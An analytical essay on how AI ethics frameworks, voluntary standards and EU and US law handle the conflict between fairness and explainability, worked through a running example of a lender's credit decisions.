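Floridi and Cowls treat explicability as the principle that enables the other four. To do good with AI and avoid harm, people must understand what it is doing to society. To keep their autonomy, they must know how an AI system would act before they hand it a decision. For AI to be just, people must know whom to hold accountable when something goes badly wrong, which requires understanding why it happened.

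The argument about justice is weaker than it seems, because anyone can check the secret score's approval rates by counting. If the score later starts to favour one group, a regulator can hold the lender's managers responsible even if nobody understands the formula. Understanding the formula would help the managers find and correct the cause, so explicability supports justice but isn't always necessary for it.

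Explicability need not give way whenever it conflicts with justice, because on Floridi and Cowls's account it also serves autonomy. If the lender switched to the secret score, its decisions would be fairer, but applicants could no longer plan for their next application. The lender would then have to weigh justice against autonomy, and the framework does not rank those two.

### What the official lists ask for

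Three official lists of AI ethics principles have had wide support. An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote the first, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, issued the second, *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and last revised it in May 2024. By the OECD's count in *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions have endorsed its principles. The third is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021.

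| List | Under fairness or justice | Under transparency or explicability | Who should act, and for whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Cowls | End unfair discrimination, share benefits and preserve solidarity | Make AI intelligible and make somebody answerable for it | Every organisation that designs or uses AI, for experts and non-experts alike |
| EU expert group | Avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to disabled people and involve those with a stake | Explain decisions "in a manner adapted to the stakeholder concerned", and tell people when they are dealing with AI | Developers and deployers, for whoever has a stake in the system |
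| OECD | Respect non-discrimination, equality, fairness and social justice | Explain the data, factors or logic behind an output "where feasible and useful", and give people what they need to challenge it | Anyone with an active role in developing or running the system, for those it affects |
| UNESCO | Make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid discriminatory results, provide a remedy for them, and share AI's benefits within and between countries | Give people the reasons for decisions that affect their rights, and access to someone who can correct mistakes | Governments, companies and others involved with AI, for those it affects |

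None of the four entries under fairness would determine which measure the lender should use, because the lender could claim to follow any of them with either its income rule or a policy of equal approval rates.

The entries under transparency are more specific. The OECD's text asks for an explanation of the factors behind an output only "where feasible and useful", but this condition does not apply to its separate request for information that lets people challenge the output. A lender with an opaque model might therefore leave out the model's logic, but it should still give a refused applicant information to use in an appeal, such as the income figure it has on file. UNESCO goes further and calls for a meaningful explanation with every decision whose effects are neither temporary, easily reversible nor otherwise low-risk. That would probably include a refused mortgage but might not include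 a refused store card.

UNESCO also suggests that transparency can include telling people whether fairness measures are in place. This resembles a small part of the fairness explanation that Deepak P and colleagues propose. Under UNESCO's suggestion, a loan applicant would learn that the lender checks its approval rates, but not which rates it considers fair or why.

All three official lists cover challenges to decisions, which IFF leaves out, but they do so under different headings. The EU group lists redress under accountability, and the OECD lists the information needed for a challenge under transparency. UNESCO puts remedies for discrimination under fairness, while its transparency principle includes the chance to have a decision reviewed. A company that compared only the headings could easily miss these differences.

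### How often each demand appears

The best-known survey of AI ethics guidelines is *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They found 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI and coded the contents by hand. Transparency appeared in 73 documents (87%) and justice or fairness in 68 (81%), so at least 57 must have included both. No principle appeared in every document.

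Jobin and colleagues grouped interpretability and explainability with disclosure and communication, so a company that promised only to reveal when it uses AI could count towards the 73. The figures therefore don't show how many organisations wanted AI decisions to be understandable. The fairness category was just as broad and included accessibility, diversity and the right to challenge a decision.

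The order also varies between counts. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), another early count, found fairness in 17 guidelines and transparency in 15. Neither result is strong evidence of which demand people consider more important, because a writer can mention a principle without giving it much weight. Jobin and colleagues suggest that transparency may be so common partly because it is a condition for other principles rather than an ethical principle in itself. They quote a description of it as a condition for "enabling or impairing" those principles. Disclosure can impair fairness, for example, by helping applicants game a fair test.

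Organisations often used the same words but wanted different things. For transparency, companies mostly suggested technical solutions, while data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits. Companies also referred to discrimination much less often than to fairness or bias. This choice of word can affect how a company responds, because bias may sound like an engineering fault, whereas people can sue over discrimination.

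The 84 documents came mainly from rich countries, with 20 from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom. No African or South American country had issued one of its own. The search method may explain part of this, since Jobin and colleagues included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Their count also predates UNESCO's Recommendation, which has much wider international backing.

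The principles of AI4People, the European Commission's expert group and the OECD are similar partly because they share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus. Floridi chaired AI4People, a European forum that used the five principles in its advice to the Commission, and also sat on the Commission's expert group. Floridi and Cowls report that the group's guidelines largely adopted their framework and then influenced the OECD's principles.

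### Choosing between a fair decision and an explained one

Jobin and colleagues found that the documents they read left it unclear which principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them. The three official lists mostly leave this unclear too. The OECD calls its principles "complementary" and wants people to consider them as a whole. The Commission's summary of its expert group's seven requirements does not rank them by importance.

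Suppose the lender has to choose between its published income rule and the secret score, which equalises approval rates. The OECD calls for respect for fairness without qualification, but for an explanation of the factors only where this is feasible and useful. Which option better fits this wording depends on how the lender defines fairness. If fairness means equal approval rates, the wording seems to favour the secret score. If it means treating people with the same income alike, the income rule meets both demands.

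UNESCO comes closest to a rule of priority. It accepts that its principles may conflict in practice and asks for each case to be assessed with respect for human rights and the principle of proportionality. Any limit on a human right must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. UNESCO expects such judgements will usually involve consulting the people concerned.

This is a reason to put fairness first, because non-discrimination is a human right, but UNESCO also connects transparency with rights. It warns that people who can't effectively challenge a decision may lose their right to a fair trial or an effective remedy. It also allows organisations to limit explanations for the sake of principles "such as privacy, safety and security". Fairness is not among these examples, though "such as" means that it could also qualify.

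The necessity requirement could still help the lender. Before giving up explanations to equalise approval rates, the lender would have to ask whether it could equalise them in a more open way, such as by publishing a rule that approves the 250 highest earners in each group. If the law forbids that rule because it uses group membership, UNESCO's approach leaves the lender to judge whether it is more proportionate to lose the explanations or the equal approval rates.

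F&I is more definite because it ranks fair decisions above ordinary explanations. A body with 193 member states would find it harder to agree on such a ranking.

### Whether principles can guide developers

Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that apparent agreement on principles hides deep political and moral disagreement. AI ethics borrowed much of its approach from medicine, but Mittelstadt finds that AI development lacks four things that make principles work in medicine.

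Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a professional duty to put the patient's interests first. A company that develops AI owes its main duty to shareholders, and its interests may conflict with those of the people its system judges. A lender, for example, profits from avoiding defaults, even if it does so by refusing many people who would have repaid.

Medicine also has a long professional history, during which doctors have revised their standards in response to failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition. They may never see the effects of their choices, whereas doctors often do.

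The third difference is that medicine has established ways of turning principles into practice, through ethics committees, professional boards and decisions in earlier cases. A developer has to do much of this work alone. Suppose everyone at the lender agrees that loans should be fair. Someone must still turn this principle into a norm, such as "good payers in both groups should have the same chance of a loan", and then into a technical requirement, such as "true positive rates must be within two percentage points of each other". People who accept the principle may reject the norm because they prefer predictive parity. Mittelstadt therefore argues that each step needs its own justification beyond agreement on the principle.

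Finally, negligent doctors can lose their licence, and patients can sue them. Most software developers don't need a licence, so expulsion from a professional association doesn't stop them working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of ethics of the ACM, a large computing association, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis in which codes of conduct reduced unethical behaviour only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

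One reply is that few people expect principles to work alone. Floridi and Cowls present theirs as a basis for laws, technical standards and good practice in particular fields, and say that good results will also depend on regulation. That narrows the disagreement to how much the principles contribute. Mittelstadt would consider the approach successful if it led to unified regulation that gave developers clear duties to the people their systems affect.

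The preamble to the EU's AI Act recalls the expert group's seven principles, but that alone gives a refused applicant nothing to enforce. The OECD concluded in a 2024 review that its own recommendation had become a significant reference for national policy. The review is evidence of influence on governments, though the OECD was assessing its own work, and it shows little about whether applicants get fairer decisions or clearer reasons.

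The contrast with medicine is also a matter of degree. Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals face financial pressure, that medical codes have not prevented all serious wrongdoing, and that some uses of AI are already regulated. Lending is one of those uses, and US lenders must give reasons for refusals whatever principles they have signed. The lender is therefore more accountable than AI developers in general, but its interests still conflict with those of applicants.

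Mittelstadt's proposals include licences for developers of high-risk systems, independent audits, and detailed case studies of AI products in commercial use. Of these, case studies would help most when fairness and interpretability conflict. If lenders published how they chose between equal approval rates and clear reasons for their decisions, and what happened to their applicants afterwards, others would have precedents to follow or criticise, as doctors do.

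## How laws and management standards put the two demands into practice

An organisation that has to act on these principles usually has two separate jobs, and finishing one rarely counts towards the other. For fairness it tests data and compares outcomes, and for interpretability it writes documents and letters for particular readers.

### Voluntary standards

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI in any industry. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, with "explainable and interpretable" and "fair with harmful bias managed" as separate items. NIST wants organisations to balance the seven according to how they use the system, but does not rank them.

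NIST also distinguishes "explanation" from "interpretation", which many writers use interchangeably. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation gives the output's meaning for its intended use. If the lender used a scorecard, the points for each feature would explain a score of 55. An officer could interpret that score by knowing that about half of the people who receive it default.

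The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The lender would first make someone responsible for the model (govern), then write down what the model is for and whom it could harm (map). Under "measure", it would test for the biases it had identified and document the results. As a separate item, it would explain, validate and document the model, and interpret its output in context. Finally, it would decide what to do about the problems it found (manage), which might mean not using the model.

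NIST's *Measure*, a page of advice on the framework's third function, asks organisations to document whatever they will not or cannot measure. The lender would therefore have to record that it cannot calculate its error rates. But the framework sets no limit on differences between groups, so the lender could complete every step and still approve 70% of group A and 30% of group D.

NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework, though version 1.0 remains on its site. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction does not mention fairness by name.

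Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard applies to the company's own teams. The second version, released in June 2022, has 17 goals and also puts fairness and transparency under different headings. One fairness goal covers systems that allocate resources or opportunities in areas such as finance. The team must identify the demographic groups at risk, check whether its data represents them, and compare the rates at which the system allocates those resources or opportunities to each group. It must then reconsider the design, including the training data and the features, to reduce the differences.

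One of the transparency goals covers systems that inform decisions about people. The team must identify who will use the system to make decisions and who will be subject to them. It must design the system so that these people can interpret its behaviour and avoid trusting it too much, then define a way to test whether they can.

The fairness test is close to demographic parity, since it compares allocation rates. The transparency test is a study of people, much like the experiments Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend. The lender's income rule would do badly on the fairness test and well on the transparency test, and a good result with loan officers would not reduce the 40-point gap.

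### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires similar work for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it; a lender that builds its own model is both. The table lists the Act's main duties on bias and explanation, along with an older duty from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

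| Duty | Who owes it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10: examine data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's rights, and take steps against them | Provider | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13: give deployers instructions that let them interpret the output and use it properly | Provider | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86: on request, explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision | Deployer | Starting date open to argument |
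| GDPR, Article 15: give "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision | Whoever makes the automated decision | In force since 2018 |

Articles 10 and 13 were due to apply to credit assessment from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them by 16 months, as the National Law Review reports. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated by its research service in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first such standard only in October 2026. It covers quality management, and the rest are unfinished, so providers still have no harmonised standard for examining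 data for bias.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, which suggests that it applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Given this uncertainty, a cautious lender would answer requests for explanation now.

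Article 10 concerns a provider's data, and good data would not by itself equalise the lender's approvals. Group D in the example has lower incomes, so a provider could correct every error in its records and still build a model that approves 30% of the group. Older EU directives cover that result. They ban discrimination by race and sex in access to goods and services, including indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A lender can defend such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim in a proportionate way. It could point out that high-income applicants are more likely to repay, but a court might ask whether it could also have identified the low-income applicants who would repay.

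Article 13 of the EU AI Act is one of the few places where a single document serves both fairness and interpretability. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A lender that bought a credit model could therefore learn from the instructions that the model is less accurate for one group of applicants.

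Testing for racial bias requires data on people's race, which the GDPR specially protects. The AI Act originally gave providers of high-risk systems a limited exception for detecting and correcting bias. The Omnibus amendment extends the legal basis for such processing, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Some organisations may therefore be allowed to use such data to look for bias more than a year before Article 10 requires them to check for it.

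The AI Act might not apply to the lender's original rule, "approve everyone with a high income", because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The discrimination directives and the GDPR still apply to it.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025 is the fullest statement of what an EU lender must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked the agency how it had reached that rating, and the dispute went through the Austrian courts.

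The Court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

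The Court held that an agency claiming an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot rule out disclosure just because a company claims secrecy.

The lender could write to a low-income applicant: "We decided automatically, using only your income last year, which our records put at €19,000. We would have approved you if it had been above €30,000." The applicant could then correct a wrong figure or plan to apply again. But because the explanation leaves out approval rates, even a good one could give a member of group D no evidence of discrimination.

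The secret score is harder to explain, and the lender may not be the one who has to explain it. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The company that sells the secret score would then owe applicants the explanation. If loan officers gave the score little weight and decided each case themselves, this GDPR right might not apply. Article 86 is broader because it also covers decisions that a person makes using the output of a high-risk system.

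### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the principal reasons or explain how to get them.

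The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but not in much detail. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. Under the income rule, a letter giving only "income" as the reason would probably be enough. The applicant would not learn how much more income they needed, which they would learn under the Court of Justice's approach.

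Lenders that use scoring systems also have some freedom in choosing which reasons to list. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and list the factors with the largest shortfalls.

| | Income | Payment history | Time in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
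| Refused applicant | 10 | 30 | 15 | 55 |
| Average of those who just passed | 20 | 32 | 18 | 70 |
| Average of all applicants | 22 | 45 | 17 | 84 |

The applicant lost the most points on income (10) compared with people who just passed, but on payment history (15) compared with all applicants. The lender could lawfully list either factor first. For a scorecard like this, the comparison with all applicants gives the same figures as the version of SHAP that fills in missing features at random from the applicant pool, so the regulation allows a disagreement like the one between explanation methods. This disagreement does little harm with three factors, since the lender can list them all. It could matter a good deal with 50 factors because, according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

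The rules make no exception for models that nobody can explain. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Lenders that use post-hoc explanations must be able to check that these approximations are accurate, and the CFPB warned that this may be impossible with less interpretable models.

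The Bureau withdrew that circular in May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the use of its sample refusal forms and dozens of other documents. In the notice of withdrawal (Federal Register, 2025), it described such guidance as generally non-binding and said it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. The withdrawal did not change the duty to give reasons, which is in the statute, or the passages of Regulation B that the circular relied on. For example, a lender still cannot satisfy the rule by writing that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders no longer have a plain official statement that opacity is no defence, and they may also see less risk of the Bureau pursuing them.

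US law is stricter on interpretability than the F&I framework, because an American lender that cannot name the factors behind a refusal cannot satisfy the regulation with a fairness explanation instead, even a sincere account of its values.

Adding human review does not remove the duty either. If the lender copied Buijsman's health insurer, officers would decide every application that the opaque model had not approved. When an officer refuses one of these applications, the CFPB commentary requires reasons from both stages, so the lender would still need to know what had lowered the applicant's score.

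Congress wanted the notices partly as a protection against discrimination. The CFPB circular quotes court rulings saying that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. That is plausible for a lender tempted to refuse people because of their sex, who would have to lie in the letter, but much less plausible for one that discriminates through a proxy. A lender that refused everyone from South College could truthfully give "college attended" as the reason to all 450 refused members of group D, and the commentary accepts a true reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

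### Discrimination in American lending

ECOA also bans lending discrimination based on race, sex, religion, age and several other characteristics. All sides agree that it covers disparate treatment, but they dispute whether it covers disparate impact, the unjustified effect of a neutral policy on a group.

For decades Regulation B included an "effects test" for disparate impact. Under that test, the lender would have had to justify group D's approval rate, which was 43% of group A's. It could have cited the difference in repayment between high-income and low-income borrowers. A challenger could have replied that rent records would identify reliable borrowers and narrow the gap, and the outcome might have depended on whether the lender could reasonably have used those records.

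In April 2026 the Bureau removed the effects test. The regulation's official page, the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, states the Bureau's new position that ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The Bureau would therefore no longer treat approval rates of 70% and 30% alone as a possible breach. If the lender had picked income or college to keep group D out, that would still be intentional discrimination.

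Courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the statute, the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the change. Rouzer (2026) sets out their case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes theirs as the second such suit.

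Other laws still cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act does, which matters for mortgages, and some states have their own rules. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The lender's example only partly supports this argument. With good rent records, the lender could equalise approvals without looking at anyone's group. If it knew only income, it would have to stop favouring people with high incomes to equalise approvals without using group, and many more borrowers would default.

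The same federal rule ended one lawful way of using group membership directly. Lenders can still run "special purpose credit programs" for people who would otherwise struggle to borrow, but they may no longer define who qualifies by race, colour, national origin or sex. The CFPB also imposed further conditions on for-profit lenders. If groups A and D were races, the lender could not use such a program to reserve 250 loans for group D.

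American lenders also have trouble measuring their own fairness. Regulation B generally stops them from asking applicants for their race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages, where the government wants the data for monitoring. A car lender may therefore be able to give every rejected applicant an accurate explanation but have no reliable way to calculate its approval rates by race or sex.

### The lender under both systems

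The table applies these duties to four policies and assumes that groups A and D are races. "Explanation" means the US notice of reasons and the GDPR right as the Court of Justice interprets it. The EU column on discrimination refers to the equality directives.

| Policy | Explanation | Discrimination, US | Discrimination, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone with a high income (70% of A, 30% of D) | Easy in both places | Lawful in the Bureau's view; some state laws may require a justification | Indirect discrimination unless the lender can justify it |
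| Approve everyone from North College (90% of A, 10% of D) | Easy in both places | Unlawful if the lender chose college to exclude group D; otherwise as above | Very hard to justify, because income predicts repayment better and leaves a smaller gap |
| Secret score (50% of each group) | The lender breaches the US duty if it cannot name the factors; in the EU, a court or regulator can examine the formula | No gap in approvals, but unlawful if the formula uses race | The same |
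| Separate lotteries that give each group 250 loans | Possible, but the lender must disclose that it used race | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination, unless national law allows it as positive action |

The college rule and the secret score show how a lender can meet one duty and breach the other. Under the college rule, every refusal letter is accurate, and the problem is visible only when somebody compares the two groups. The secret score produces equal approval rates, but a refusal letter that cites only the score breaks US law.

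In the lottery example, complying with the duty to explain would reveal a breach of the duty not to discriminate. When US lenders refuse an applicant, they must disclose every factor that was a principal reason. The lender refused a high-income applicant in group A because of a draw it held separately for that group, so an honest notice would have to mention race and would be strong evidence against the lender.

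To defend the income rule in the EU, or in a state with its own disparate-impact law, the lender would need records that no applicant sees: approvals and repayments by group, evidence that income predicts repayment, and the alternatives it tested, with the effect of each on defaults and on the gap. To show that it met the duty to explain, it would need copies of its letters and proof that the stated reasons match what the model did. Only the description of the model is likely to appear in both sets of records.

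### Evidence of compliance

Nobody can yet measure compliance with Articles 10 and 13 of the AI Act, because they do not apply until December 2027, but a New York City hiring law gives some idea of what may happen. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and to tell candidates when they use these tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it. Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above the 80% guideline, possibly because employers with worse results had decided that the law did not apply to them.

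Rouzer cites figures showing that in 2023 applicants of colour were still more likely than white applicants to be denied a mortgage, regardless of income, credit score and loan size. This is evidence that disparities have persisted through five decades of ECOA, but it does not show how large they would have been without the law or whether refusal letters reduced them.

American regulators will also collect less of the information that could answer such questions. In a second rule, from May 2026, the CFPB reduced the data that lenders must report on small business loans, dropping the reasons for denial and the finer categories of race and ethnicity. Researchers could have used both to check whether lenders give different reasons for denying similar businesses whose owners are of different races.
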